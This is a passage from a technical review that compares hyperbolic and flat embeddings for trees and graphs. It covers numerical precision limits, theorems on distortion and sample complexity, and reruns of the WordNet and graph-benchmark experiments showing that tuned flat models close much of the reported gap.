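| 16-bit (bfloat16) | 8 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 1 / 0 |

Training in the Poincaré ball can stall well before a point reaches the rim. Gradient descent there multiplies the slope of the loss by about δ², where δ is the point's small coordinate distance from the rim. Mishne and colleagues show that at δ = 10⁻⁸, a hyperbolic distance of 19 from the center, the step is about as small as the rounding error, and the point stops moving. Training then can't reach the outer half of the ball's 64-bit range. The Lorentz model takes larger steps and doesn't stall there. This result relies on the slope in ball coordinates staying bounded. If the loss keeps changing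 at a steady rate per unit of hyperbolic distance, the slope grows like 1/δ, and points can travel further before they stall.

As a remedy, Mishne and colleagues store an ordinary flat vector and interpret it through the exponential map, so that its direction and length give the hyperbolic point's direction and distance from the origin. The vector can grow without reaching a boundary, and it gave better tree embeddings than either standard model. *Numerical Aspects of Hyperbolic Geometry* (Celińska-Kopczyńska and Kopczyński, 2024) similarly found that polar coordinates, which also store a distance and a direction, did best in six precision tests in two and three dimensions. But the number of bits still limits precision. In the plane, 64-bit numbers distinguish directions only down to an angle of about 10⁻¹⁶, so at distance 50 from the origin, distinct points on the same circle must be at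 least about 25 apart.

How a program computes distances matters as much as how it stores points. Klein, Lang and colleagues (2026), in their paper on the *hyperbolix* software library, trace the Lorentz model's early failures to one subtraction. For two nearby points at distance a from the origin, the distance formula subtracts two almost equal numbers that grow like e^(2a). In 32-bit arithmetic the result is useless from about a = 9, although the stored coordinates are accurate to about a = 16. Klein and colleagues replace the formula with a sum of two nonnegative terms, one for the difference in radius and one for the difference in direction. The error then grows gradually, but its median still reaches 10% at a = 16. For the Poincaré ball, they find that even 64-bit arithmetic fails past about 24, well short of the theoretical limit of 38.

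This is why published rankings of the two models contradict each other. *GGBall* (2025), a graph-generation method, uses the Poincaré ball because of a test that mapped vectors into hyperbolic space and back. In 64 dimensions, the error was near machine precision for the ball and averaged 2,959 for the Lorentz model. In Klein and colleagues' eight-dimensional version of the test, the ball lost accuracy first, and their Lorentz formulas stayed accurate up to distance 20.

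In neural networks, numerical failures often start in the final classification layer. *Klein Neural Networks++* (2026) reran training runs that had ended in invalid numbers and found the first bad value in that layer in all nine reproduced failures. Points can also move outwards too quickly. In the first hyperbolic version of *RiLM* (2026), a small language model, the internal state reached a coordinate radius of 0.999 within three steps. There it was almost equally far from all 2,000 words in the vocabulary, and the model's predictions were no better than uniform guessing. A different update rule helped, but more precision would not have, because that radius corresponds to a distance of only 7.6 from the origin, far inside the 32-bit limit.

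Outputs can also move away from the origin too slowly. *Fast and Geometrically Grounded Lorentz Neural Networks* (2026) proves that with the usual Lorentz layers, the outputs' distance from the origin grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Volume in hyperbolic space grows exponentially with distance, so the volume the outputs can reach grows only as a power of the number of steps, and the main advantage of hyperbolic space is lost. The paper proposes a layer whose outputs move outwards at a steady rate.

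### What goes wrong with a cycle

A ring of six nodes has no branches, and a tree can't represent it. Removing one link turns the ring into a chain, but the two nodes that link connected are now five links apart, or n − 1 links apart in a ring of n nodes.

Placing the ring directly in hyperbolic space avoids the cut but still distorts the distances. The true distances from any node are 1, 2 and 3. On a regular hexagon in the flat plane, they are in the ratio 1 : 1.73 : 2, a worst-case distortion of 1.5. On a hyperbolic circle, the paths between all pairs bend towards the centre, and the distances become more alike as the ring grows. The distortion is 2.35 with links of length 5 and 2.73 with links of 14.2, the length that guarantees a distortion of at most 1.1 for a binary tree. It approaches 3 as the links get longer, and is close to 1.5 only when the ring is so small that the space around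 it is almost flat. No single scale therefore suits a graph with both branches and cycles, since longer links reduce the distortion of the branches but increase that of the cycles.

De Sa and colleagues saw the effect in real data. They approximated each graph by a tree, adding nodes where these helped, and then applied Sarkar's construction. The average distortion was 0.006 for the moss tree, 0.147 for a network of 516 diseases with 1,188 links, and 0.354 for a network of 4,158 physicists with 13,428 co-authorship links. The MAP was 1.0, 0.822 and 0.696, respectively. On the disease network, a standard flat method with up to 200 dimensions reached a MAP of 0.999.

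### Construction against training

Nickel and Kiela's embeddings, and most that followed in machine learning, come from gradient descent on a loss function. Van Spengler and Mettes compared them with direct constructions in the same ten-dimensional hyperbolic space, using 64-bit arithmetic and trees whose longest paths had only 8 links. When each node had three children, Nickel and Kiela's method gave a worst-case distortion of 169 and a MAP of 0.8, compared with 1.07 and 1.00 for the construction. With seven children per node, the trained MAP fell to 0.24, while the construction's stayed at 1.00. Van Spengler and Mettes acknowledge that longer training and better settings would narrow the gap, but don't expect it to close.

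Better training recovers part of the loss. *A Geometry-Aware Algorithm to Learn Hierarchical Embeddings in Hyperbolic Space* (2024) changes the training procedure but not the space. Its method reached a MAP of 0.998 on a synthetic hierarchy and beat both of Nickel and Kiela's methods on real datasets, most clearly on very bushy ones.

Meanwhile, network scientists and algorithm researchers had developed their own methods. Many assume that nodes are points in a hyperbolic disc and that two nodes are less likely to be linked the farther apart they are. A node's distance from the centre reflects how many links it has, and its angle reflects which nodes it resembles. The algorithm then looks for the coordinates that make the observed network most probable. Bläsius and colleagues published a fast method of this kind in 2016, a year before Nickel and Kiela's first paper. Celińska-Kopczyńska and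 Kopczyński (2026), in *Bridging ML and algorithms*, compared it with the Poincaré and Lorentz embeddings on real and simulated networks and found that it was about 100 times faster, with results of similar and sometimes better quality.

Speed aside, no method is best on every network. Jankowski, Kitsak and Celińska-Kopczyńska (2026), in *Hyperbolic Graph Embedders for Link Prediction and Topology Reconstruction*, tested how well 13 methods in the hyperbolic plane recover links withheld from a network. On networks generated from the hyperbolic model, a method that fits this model came first. On 11 real networks, that method fell behind. The top four there included two hybrids that refine trained coordinates by maximising the likelihood, and a baseline that uses no geometry and only counts the neighbours two nodes share.

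All 13 methods use the same space, so the differences between them come from the way they fit the points. The same is true of the WordNet scores. A 200-dimensional hyperbolic space contains the hyperbolic plane, so it can hold the embedding that scored 0.989. The trained embeddings' score of 0.87 therefore reflects their training and numerical precision, and early trained results understate what hyperbolic space can hold.

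Comparisons between trained models are also weak evidence of how much better hyperbolic space is than flat space, because the gap partly reflects how far training fell short of the best possible embedding in each space. Theorems show that hyperbolic space is better for trees in two dimensions, but with hundreds of dimensions flat space can also hold large trees with moderate distortion. If a trained flat model with hundreds of dimensions ranks neighbours far worse than a hyperbolic one, the cause is more likely to be training than geometry.

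## Does a better-fitting geometry reduce the number of examples needed?

The hyperbolic plane can hold a large tree almost exactly, so it avoids an approximation error that the flat plane cannot. A learner might still need just as many examples to find the right embedding. The number of examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with a given confidence is its sample complexity. To prove that hyperbolic space lowers it, one has to show that some hyperbolic learner succeeds with a certain number of examples (an upper bound) and that every flat learner fails on the same task with that number (a lower bound). Two upper bounds are not enough, because if one theorem limits a hyperbolic learner's error to 10% and another limits a flat learner's error to 30%, the flat learner may still make fewer mistakes.

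### Finding a path through a tree

Rawal and Vishwanath set out to prove both halves. Their task uses a tree of depth R in which every node has m children, and the learner must find one unknown path from the root to a leaf. Each training example comes about as follows:

1. Choose a depth i at random between 1 and R.
2. Follow the unknown path down to depth i − 1 and pick a random leaf below the node there.
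3. Label the leaf 1 if it also lies below the path's next node, and 0 if not.
4. Flip the label with a fixed probability ρ, which is less than one half.

The learner receives the leaf's position in the representation space, the depth i and the label. If the path runs through *mammal*, *dog* and *poodle*, one example might be a random dog with a label for whether it is a poodle. Rawal and Vishwanath chose this task because many classifiers also work down a taxonomy, choosing among the children of one category at each step.

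The flat half of the proof starts from the two leaves that the packing bound forces together in the binary tree of depth 40, at least 42 links apart but within 0.002 of each other in a flat disc of radius 1. Rawal and Vishwanath define a function that is +1 on the branch with one of these leaves, −1 on the branch with the other, and 0 on all remaining leaves. Measured along the tree, this function is smooth, because it needs at least 42 links to change by 2. In the disc it must change by 2 within a distance of 0.002. The largest rate at which a function's output can change per unit of distance in its input is its Lipschitz constant, and here it must be at least about 1,000. For a flat ball of radius B in k dimensions, it must be at least of order

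m^(R/(2k)) / B,

which grows exponentially with depth if k and B stay fixed.

To fit this function, a learner must allow steep functions, which leaves it very many to choose among. Rawal and Vishwanath use the fat-shattering dimension to measure how many. This is the size of the largest set of points on which the allowed functions can produce every combination of high and low values. By a standard theorem, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to this dimension. Steep functions can give opposite values to points very close together, so the dimension grows exponentially with R.

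In hyperbolic space, Sarkar's construction gives each child's subtree a cone of its own. A boundary can then separate one child's leaves from its siblings' with a margin that doesn't shrink with depth, so a function with a constant Lipschitz constant is enough. To find the path, the learner treats each depth separately. It groups the examples by the child that each leaf lies below, averages the labels in each group, and picks the child with the highest average. For an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, this takes a number of examples of order

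m R log(mR/δ) / ((1 − 2ρ)² ε²).

No representation lets the learner succeed with far fewer examples. Identifying one of the m^R paths takes R log m units of information. An example can help distinguish two candidate paths only if its leaf lies below one of the two children where the paths split, which happens with probability at most 2/m. Each example therefore supplies information of order 1/m at most, so the learner needs at least order m R log m examples. This lower bound matches the upper bound apart from the accuracy terms and a factor of about log R. For the binary tree of depth 40, m R log m is about 55, whereas the tree has more than a trillion leaves.

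### What the gap depends on

The Lipschitz constant is exponential only when the number of dimensions is fixed. The table shows how quickly the required constant falls as dimensions are added, for the binary tree of depth 40. The flat ball has radius 40, the distance from the root to a leaf, so that both spaces measure distance in links. The last column compares the Lipschitz constant that the packing bound requires of a flat predictor with the one needed along the tree.

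| Flat dimensions | Two leaves 42 or more links apart lie within | Flat predictor must be steeper by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 540 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 53 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 27 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 80 | no requirement |

The requirement disappears at about 13 dimensions. If the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the depth, m^(R/(2k)) stays constant, so the exponential gap disappears too. Flat space also limits how steep a predictor needs to be, because an embedding with worst-case distortion D makes a smooth function on the tree at most D times steeper, after rescaling. For the binary tree of depth 20 in 768 flat dimensions, D is below 5, so a flat predictor never has to be more than five times as steep as the tree requires.

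Rawal and Vishwanath also prove that a small number of features limits a linear readout in any geometry. A balanced tree with N leaves has N − 1 independent contrasts, each of which compares the leaves below different children of one node. A linear readout from k features captures, on average, at most a fraction k/(N − 1) of each contrast. With 768 features and the million leaves of the depth-20 tree, this fraction is 0.07%. They extend this limit to networks that apply nonlinear layers after a narrow linear one, but it does not hold there, because a single feature that numbers the leaves from 1 to N is enough for a suitable nonlinear function to reproduce any contrast.

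A flat ball can keep all of a tree's leaves apart if its radius grows exponentially with the tree's depth. Rawal and Vishwanath reply that such a ball holds exponentially many well-separated points, which again increases the number of examples needed. But the hyperbolic embedding also holds exponentially many well-separated points, one for every leaf, so the same argument should apply to it.

The flat lower bound is for learning an arbitrary function of limited steepness, whereas the hyperbolic upper bound is for picking one of m^R paths. On the flat learner's task, a hyperbolic learner also needs a number of examples exponential in depth, even if the functions are only as steep as Rawal and Vishwanath's own targets, which is 2/R, or 0.05 per link at depth 40. Choosing one leaf below each of the 2³⁰ nodes at depth 30 gives a set of leaves that are all at least 22 links apart. A function can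 therefore take the value 0.5 or −0.5 on each leaf, in any combination, without exceeding that steepness, so the fat-shattering dimension is at least a billion. This argument uses only distances, so it applies in hyperbolic space, and it still holds if the embedding distorts distances by a factor of 1.1.

On the path task, a flat learner needs no more examples than the hyperbolic learner if every leaf has its own point in flat space and the learner has a table of those points. The hyperbolic learner's method of grouping and averaging uses no distances. It requires only knowing which child each leaf lies below, so the flat learner can apply it too, even when two leaves are only 0.002 apart. A flat disc of radius 1 can hold all 2⁴⁰ leaves about 0.0000017 apart, a spacing that 32-bit numbers can distinguish. In the hyperbolic plane, with links of length 3.4, the leaves lie 136 from the centre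 and need almost 200 bits per coordinate.

A limit on steepness rules out such a table. Rawal and Vishwanath justify the limit by noting that common training techniques, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), favour smooth functions. This is a good reason to expect trouble for flat models with few dimensions. Their proof shows that such a model cannot smoothly represent some simple functions of the tree, which is a form of approximation error. It does not show that flat space needs exponentially more examples than hyperbolic space on the same task.

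The example count for the path task also leaves out the examples used to learn the embedding, which already encodes the whole tree and gives each leaf its position. When a model has to learn the positions from noisy data, the extra room in hyperbolic space can become a disadvantage, because a model that can represent more patterns can also fit more of the noise.

### The price of extra room

Suzuki, Nitanda and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Bound for Hyperbolic Ordinal Embedding*, gave the first bound on this cost. Their learner sees comparisons of the form "item i is more similar to j than to k", some of them wrong, and places N items in a ball of radius B so that the distances agree with as many comparisons as possible. After n comparisons, the gap between the learned embedding's error and that of the best embedding in the ball is at most of order

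e^(2B) · √(N ln N / n)

in hyperbolic space, if n is large. For flat space, an earlier bound by Jain, Jamieson and Nowak has B² in place of e^(2B). At radius 5 these factors are 22,026 and 25. Ignoring constants, the hyperbolic learner would need about 780,000 times as many comparisons to bring its bound down to the flat one.

The exponential factor follows the volume of the hyperbolic ball, and Suzuki and colleagues consider it reasonable given the extra space. However, part of the factor comes from their choice of score, cosh d, which itself grows exponentially with the distance d. They compare cosh d instead of d because cosh d is an inner product in Lorentz coordinates (up to its sign), so existing theory for linear predictors applies.

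They conclude that hyperbolic space is a poor choice where flat space can represent the data well. For trees, hyperbolic space can still do better if there are enough comparisons to learn from. If a node has six neighbours in the plane, two of them lie in directions at most 60 degrees apart, so they are no farther from each other than the more distant one is from the node. In a tree, the path between those two runs through the node, so it is longer than the path from the node to either of them. An embedding in the plane therefore gets at least one comparison wrong, however many it is trained on, while an embedding in the hyperbolic plane can satisfy them all.

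Neither bound contains the number of dimensions, so the bounds don't support the common argument that hyperbolic embeddings overfit less because they need fewer dimensions. Suzuki and colleagues list the absence of dimension as a limitation, since one would expect a low-dimensional space to generalise better.

### A tree of 156 nodes

Two years later, Suzuki, Nitanda and colleagues (2023), in *Tight and fast generalization error bound of graph embedding in metric space*, removed the exponential factor for a related task. Each example is a pair of nodes with a noisy label for whether a link joins them, and the model predicts a link when the two points lie closer than a threshold. The key observation is that no two points in a ball of radius B are more than 2B apart, however large the ball's volume. If the score is the distance itself, its range therefore grows only linearly with the radius.

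Their bound is of order F/√n, where F² is the largest possible sum of squared scores over all pairs of nodes. Ignoring the threshold, nearly all of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs in a large hyperbolic ball can be almost 2B apart at once, so F² is close to its maximum of 2N(N − 1)B². In a flat ball, the sum of squared distances is at most N²B², about half as much. (The paper gives a much smaller flat value, but its proof drops a factor of N.) At equal radius, F is therefore only about √2 times larger in hyperbolic space. If the space can also represent the best possible predictor and the labels are not too noisy, the error bound falls like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

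Suzuki and colleagues work out an example with a tree of 156 nodes, in which the root and every node in the next two levels have five children each. A quarter of the labels are wrong. They calculate that 1.19 billion examples are enough to guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that the hyperbolic plane beats every embedding in the flat plane. With squared distances as scores, the number rises to 7.43 trillion. Their earlier bound for this kind of task was more than 10⁷² examples.

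The tree has only 12,090 pairs of nodes. With 1.19 billion examples, the learner sees each pair about 98,000 times on average, so it has almost no unseen pairs to generalise to. A learner with no geometry could tally the labels for each pair and predict the majority. By a standard probability bound, about 1.5 million random examples are enough for every tally to be right with 99.9% confidence. The tree's true links then also disagree with fewer training labels than any other set of links. The hyperbolic plane can represent those links exactly, so a hyperbolic learner that minimises training mistakes would find them too. It would then beat the flat plane with about 1/800 of the theorem's data.

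The theorem requires so many more examples because it is loose on both sides. On the hyperbolic side, the proof lets the 12,090 distances vary freely and limits only their total size, so it ignores most of the constraints that the space places on them. Suzuki and colleagues point this out and expect that a better proof could lower the bound. The theorem also assumes a ball of radius 39.51, which is just beyond what the Poincaré ball can represent in 64-bit arithmetic.

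The proof counts the mistakes that any flat embedding must make by looking for nodes with six neighbours. Each such node and its neighbours form a group that forces at least one mistake, but groups that share a node count only once. At most five groups in this tree have no nodes in common. The proof therefore guarantees only five mistakes among 12,090 pairs, and the bound on the hyperbolic learner's error has to fall below that small fraction. The proof also leaves out any mistakes that the flat learner makes because its data are limited.

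The later bound reduced the number of examples required by a factor of about 10⁶³ for the same tree, noise and hyperbolic plane. Comparing the earlier upper bound with one for flat space would have suggested that hyperbolic embeddings overfit severely. The 2023 example is a sounder comparison because it sets an upper bound for hyperbolic space against a lower bound for flat space. It proves that hyperbolic space has an advantage, but the number of examples in it is a poor guide to when that advantage appears in practice.

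### A wider margin in a larger ball

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Euclidean Crowding-Driven Adaptive Euclidean-Hyperbolic Graph Learning*, argue for hyperbolic space by a different route. Their model also predicts links from distances, with the score (r − d)/t, where r is a threshold and t sets the scale. Let d⁺ be the largest distance between two linked nodes and d⁻ the smallest distance between two unlinked ones. With the threshold halfway between them, every pair is on the correct side by a margin of at least γ = (d⁻ − d⁺)/(2t). A standard theorem then limits the error on new pairs, with confidence 1 − δ, to

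(share of training pairs with a margin of γ or less) + (2/γ) · C + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here C is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the model's possible scores can match random labels. A larger margin makes the middle term smaller, provided C stays the same.

Chen and colleagues prove that the nodes at one depth of a tree crowd together in flat space unless the links above them stretch exponentially. They infer that the gap d⁻ − d⁺ is smaller in flat space than in hyperbolic space, and therefore that the hyperbolic bound is tighter. But they use the same C for both spaces. Multiplying every coordinate of a flat embedding by 10 while keeping t fixed makes the gap and the margin ten times larger, although the model separates exactly the same pairs. It also makes the radius of the ball that holds the points ten times larger, and in the 2023 bound by Suzuki and colleagues the complexity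 grows in proportion to that radius, so the two changes cancel. The middle term therefore depends on the ratio of the radius to the gap, and a smaller ratio gives a tighter bound.

Hyperbolic space does better than the flat plane on a binary tree of depth 20 because the flat plane cannot represent the tree, whatever the number of examples. If no link is longer than 1, all million leaves lie within 20 of the root, and the packing bound puts two of them within 0.04 of each other. Some unlinked nodes are then closer together than some linked ones, so the gap is negative and the margin bound cannot be used to compare the number of examples needed. The same happens in three dimensions.

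With many dimensions, the ranking can reverse. In Sarkar's construction with links of length 3.4, the leaves of this tree lie 20 links from the root and the gap is 0.92 links, so the ratio of radius to gap is about 22. The flat embedding with one axis for each of the tree's two million links has a radius of √20, or 4.5 links. Linked nodes are 1 apart and unlinked nodes are at least √2 apart, so the gap is 0.41 and the ratio is about 11. A random projection of this embedding onto about 12,500 dimensions can keep every squared distance within 10% of its value, which makes the ratio at most 16. These flat embeddings therefore have the tighter bound under the margin argument with the radius included. A different hyperbolic embedding might have a smaller ratio than Sarkar's. These are also all upper bounds, so they don't show which model would make fewer mistakes.

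Chen and colleagues propose 1 − d⁺/d⁻ as a measure for future work. It does not change when the whole embedding grows or shrinks. On the same tree it is 0.48 for Sarkar's construction and 0.29 for the flat embedding with one axis per link, so hyperbolic space does better by this measure. But it compares linked pairs only with the nearest unlinked ones, and it leaves out the radius, on which the complexity term depends.

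## Do hyperbolic models still win when flat ones are tuned properly?

The theorems on trees predict a large advantage for hyperbolic space in two or three dimensions and a small one in hundreds. Yet the experiment that made hyperbolic embeddings popular in machine learning showed a fivefold lead at 200 dimensions. Most of that lead came from a handicap in how the flat models were trained, which was also present in the best-known graph benchmarks.

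### The WordNet experiment

Nickel and Kiela took WordNet's 82,115 nouns and all 743,241 pairs in which one noun is a kind of the other. Distant ancestors count, so *poodle* has a link to *mammal* as well as to *dog*, and a noun has about nine such links on average. For each pair (u, v), the training procedure drew ten unrelated nouns at random and minimised

−log( e^(−d(u, v)) / Σ e^(−d(u, v′)) ),

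where the sum runs over v and the unrelated nouns. This loss is small when v lies much closer to u than the unrelated nouns do. The flat model used the squared straight-line distance as d.

The reconstruction test ranked each noun's related nouns against all the others by distance. With 200 dimensions, the flat embedding reached a mean average precision (MAP) of 0.168 and the Poincaré embedding reached 0.87. On average, a related noun ranked 1,157th in the flat embedding and about fourth in the Poincaré embedding. With five dimensions, the Poincaré embedding still reached a MAP of 0.823. A third model, also flat, added a learned offset that marks the direction from specific to general, and reached at most 0.566.

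The test requires *poodle* to lie closer to the top of the hierarchy than to its sibling *beagle*, although *beagle* is only two links away and the top is many links away. An embedding that copied the path lengths perfectly would therefore fail part of the test. De Sa and colleagues scored direct links only, so their 0.989 on WordNet and Nickel and Kiela's 0.87 come from different tasks, and better training alone would not close the gap between them.

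In *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, Bansal and Benton (2021) reran the reconstruction test with Nickel and Kiela's released code. They tuned the learning rate separately for each space and trained for 1,500 passes through the data. The table gives the MAP in percent.

| Dimensions | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, as published in 2017 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
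| Flat, rerun | 2.7 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
| Flat, rerun inside a unit ball | 2.4 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Poincaré, rerun | 85.6 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 |

At 50 dimensions the flat embedding scores 88.9 instead of 14, matching the hyperbolic one, and from 100 dimensions it scores higher. It also ranks true links better at 50 dimensions, with an average rank of 1.8 against 4.9 for the hyperbolic embedding. Three runs from different random starts differed by less than a point.

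At 20 dimensions and below, the hyperbolic model leads by as much as Nickel and Kiela reported, scoring 89.1 against the flat model's 11.2 at 20 dimensions. The flat model improves suddenly between 20 and 50 dimensions, which roughly fits the packing argument that crowding eases once the number of dimensions passes the base-2 logarithm of the number of points, here about 16. A five-dimensional hyperbolic model still scores 85.6, nearly as much as a 50-dimensional flat one, with a tenth of the numbers to store.

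Bansal and Benton's rerun may slightly understate how well the hyperbolic models do. They got a MAP of 88.6 with ten Lorentz dimensions, below the 92.8 that Nickel and Kiela had published, probably because they searched fewer settings. But Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2025) also report a better flat result, 95.1 with 128 dimensions, in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*. The paper's hyperbolic figures at ten dimensions, 86.5 and 92.8, are the ones Nickel and Kiela had published.

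### Why a unit ball hurts the flat model

When asked about the discrepancy, Nickel and Kiela replied that the original flat embeddings had used a form of regularisation (a constraint meant to prevent overfitting) that their released code switches off, but they gave no details. Bansal and Benton suspected that the original flat vectors had been forced to stay inside a ball of radius 1, which the Poincaré ball requires but flat space does not.

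They tested the idea by restoring the unit-ball constraint. The mean ranks almost matched the published ones: 2,275 against 2,286 at ten dimensions, 1,276 against 1,281 at 50, and 1,159 against 1,157 at 200. The MAP was also close, though somewhat lower. At 100 dimensions, the MAP rose from 11.2 with a ball of radius 1 to 38.3 at radius 2 and 92.3 at radii 5 and 10. A penalty on long vectors, the more usual kind of regularisation, changed almost nothing at any strength they tried. These results are strong circumstantial evidence that the published embeddings were confined to the unit ball, although Nickel and Kiela have not confirmed it.

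The flat embedding that scored 92.2 can be shrunk to fit inside the unit ball without changing any ranking, so its MAP stays the same. The ball therefore does not limit which rankings flat space can represent, but it interferes with training because the loss depends on scale. *Entity*, the noun at the top of WordNet, is linked to every other noun, so the best place for it is their common centre. Wherever the nouns are placed, the average squared distance between two of them is about twice their average squared distance from that centre. In a ball of radius R, the squared distance to an unrelated noun therefore exceeds the squared distance to *entity* by at most about R² on average.

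Bansal and Benton drew 50 unrelated nouns per link. If the draw is even, the probability that the model gives to the link with *entity* is typically at most

1 / (1 + 50 e^(−R²)),

which is 5% at radius 1, 52% at radius 2 and practically 100% at radius 5. In the unit ball the loss on these links stays high even when the ranking is already right, and training keeps pulling on them at the expense of the other links. The measured MAP rises over the same range of radii. In the Poincaré ball, distances grow without limit towards the rim, so the same constraint costs nothing.

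### Links the models had not seen

The flat model's recovery on the reconstruction test shows that its approximation error is small, but it doesn't show that the model generalises. Bansal and Benton did not test the model on held-out links because the code for that test and the exact data split were not public.

The original experiment is therefore still the only direct comparison of plain flat and hyperbolic points on such links across many dimensions. Nickel and Kiela withheld some links between nouns in the middle of the hierarchy. At 50 dimensions, the flat embedding reached a MAP of 0.286 and the Poincaré embedding 0.863. At 200 dimensions, the scores were 0.490 and 0.855. If confining points to the unit ball limited the flat model here too, which seems likely, these figures greatly overstate the gap.

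Moreira and colleagues report F1 scores for a similar test in ten dimensions. The training set contains all direct links and between 0% and 50% of the implied ones, such as *poodle–mammal*. The model must then pick out other implied links from a set with ten false links for each true one. F1 combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of true links found.

| Model | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
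|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat points, 10 dimensions | 29.4 | 75.4 | 78.4 | 78.1 |
| Poincaré points, 10 dimensions | 29.0 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 85.4 |
| Order embeddings (flat regions), 10 dimensions | 43.0 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 84.1 |
| Hyperbolic cones, 10 dimensions | 32.4 | 84.9 | 90.8 | 93.8 |
| Flat subspaces, 128 dimensions | 53.4 | 94.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |

When both models represent items as points, the hyperbolic model leads by 3.7 points given a quarter of the implied links and by 7.3 given half of them, while the flat model leads when implied links are scarce. Even at ten dimensions, where flat space reconstructs the hierarchy very badly, these leads are far smaller than the gap Nickel and Kiela reported for held-out links, where the flat model scored 0.059 and the hyperbolic model 0.852.

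How a model represents a word matters more here than the curvature of the space. Order embeddings and hyperbolic cones assign each word a region, and a general word's region contains those of the words below it. Containment shows which of two words is more general, which distance can't do because it is the same in both directions. Of the two, hyperbolic cones beat the flat order embeddings by about 10 to 15 points once some implied links are available.

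A flat model gets the best results with few implied links. Moreira and colleagues represent each word as a subspace of a 128-dimensional flat space, such as a line or a plane through the origin, and give more general words subspaces with more dimensions. This takes a matrix of 16,384 numbers per word, though they could compress the matrices about fourfold with little loss. The ten-dimensional models use ten numbers per word, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of curvature at equal size. It does show that flat space can generalise over a hierarchy.

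Nickel and Kiela also predicted withheld links in four networks of scientists who had written papers together. The flat model did much better on this task, even in 2017.

| Network | Flat, 10 dimensions | Poincaré, 10 dimensions | Flat, 100 dimensions | Poincaré, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 0.508 | 0.671 | 0.960 | 0.988 |
| Condensed matter | 0.308 | 0.539 | 0.736 | 0.758 |
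| General relativity | 0.438 | 0.660 | 0.683 | 0.697 |
| High-energy physics | 0.642 | 0.683 | 0.783 | 0.774 |

The hyperbolic lead is large at ten dimensions but at most three points at 100. On the high-energy physics network, the flat model leads from 20 dimensions on. Flat models may have looked so much better here than on WordNet because of the loss. For these networks, the probability of a link between two nodes at distance d is 1/(e^((d − r)/t) + 1), and Nickel and Kiela tuned r and t for each model. A small t magnifies small differences in distance, which makes up for a small ball.

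### Two lines of code in a graph benchmark

A graph neural network updates each node's vector using the vectors of its neighbours. In 2019, Chami and colleagues published a hyperbolic version, HGCN, along with test datasets that many later papers reused. One of these datasets, Disease, simulates an epidemic. Its graph of who infected whom is a tree, so its Gromov hyperbolicity, which measures how far a graph is from being tree-shaped, is 0. Each node also has features, a list of numbers describing the individual. In the link-prediction task, the model must distinguish withheld links from pairs of nodes that have no link. Performance is measured by ROC AUC, the percentage chance that the model ranks a true link above a false one, so guessing gives 50.

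Hyperbolic networks seemed far ahead on this task. HGCN scored 90.8, and the best later hyperbolic model scored 98.4. The standard baselines included two flat graph networks. GCN, which averages over neighbours, scored 64.7, and GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, scored 69.8. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a flat network that uses only the features and not the graph, scored 72.6.

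Katsman and Gilbert (2024), in *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning*, found two lines in the published code that squeezed every flat vector into the unit ball, perhaps a leftover from the Poincaré version. They removed the lines, capped an exponent to avoid overflow, and retrained the MLP. Its score on Disease rose from 72.6 to 98.7, with a standard deviation of 0.2 over five runs. On a second tree-shaped dataset, Disease-M, it rose from 55.3 to 99.1, while HGCN scored 78.1. On Airport, a network of flight routes, the repaired MLP scored 96.4 and the best hyperbolic model scored 97.3.

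The Disease benchmark therefore could not show whether hyperbolic space helps, since a flat network solves it without the graph. This is partly because the graph is a tree. Any two nodes in a tree have only one path between them, so withholding a link cuts the tree in two, and the remaining graph holds little information about where the link was. A model has to predict the link from the node features, which are sufficient in Disease.

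Katsman and Gilbert retrained only the MLP and copied the other scores, including those of the flat graph networks, from earlier papers. The result was also less clear on node classification, the other standard task. Repairing the MLP raised its F1 score on Disease from 28.8 to 80.3, but the best hyperbolic model scored 96.0.

Outright bugs are probably less common than weak tuning. Katsman and Gilbert also revisited a 2020 comparison of 32-dimensional embeddings on WN18RR, a dataset of several kinds of relation between WordNet entries. Models were scored by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. More tuning raised the better flat model from 0.463 to 0.466, still below its hyperbolic counterpart's 0.472. Katsman and Gilbert describe the gap as considerably smaller, but it shrank by only a third. In the other pair of models, the flat version already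 led by 0.455 to 0.447 before the extra tuning.

### A tree with uninformative features

Katsman and Gilbert built Tree1111 as a test that features alone cannot solve. It is a four-level tree of 1,111 nodes in which every node above the bottom level has ten children. Each node's features are 1,000 random numbers drawn independently of its place in the tree. On link prediction, the repaired MLP scored 54.4, close to guessing, and a flat GCN scored 55.5. HyboNet, a graph network that computes entirely in Lorentz coordinates, scored 68.4. The standard deviations over five runs were between 3.3 and 4.6.

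The hyperbolic model's lead is real, but all three scores are low for a task that a simple rule can partly solve. Every true link in this tree has at least one end that is not a leaf, whereas 81% of all unlinked pairs consist of two leaves. A rule that predicts a link wherever either node has several known links would score about 90, if the false pairs are a random sample of all unlinked ones. A model in either space could express this rule by placing well-connected nodes near the centre, where they are closer to everything else. HyboNet learned more from the graph than the flat GCN did, but neither came near the best score its space allows. The two networks also differ in their layers, not only in their geometry.

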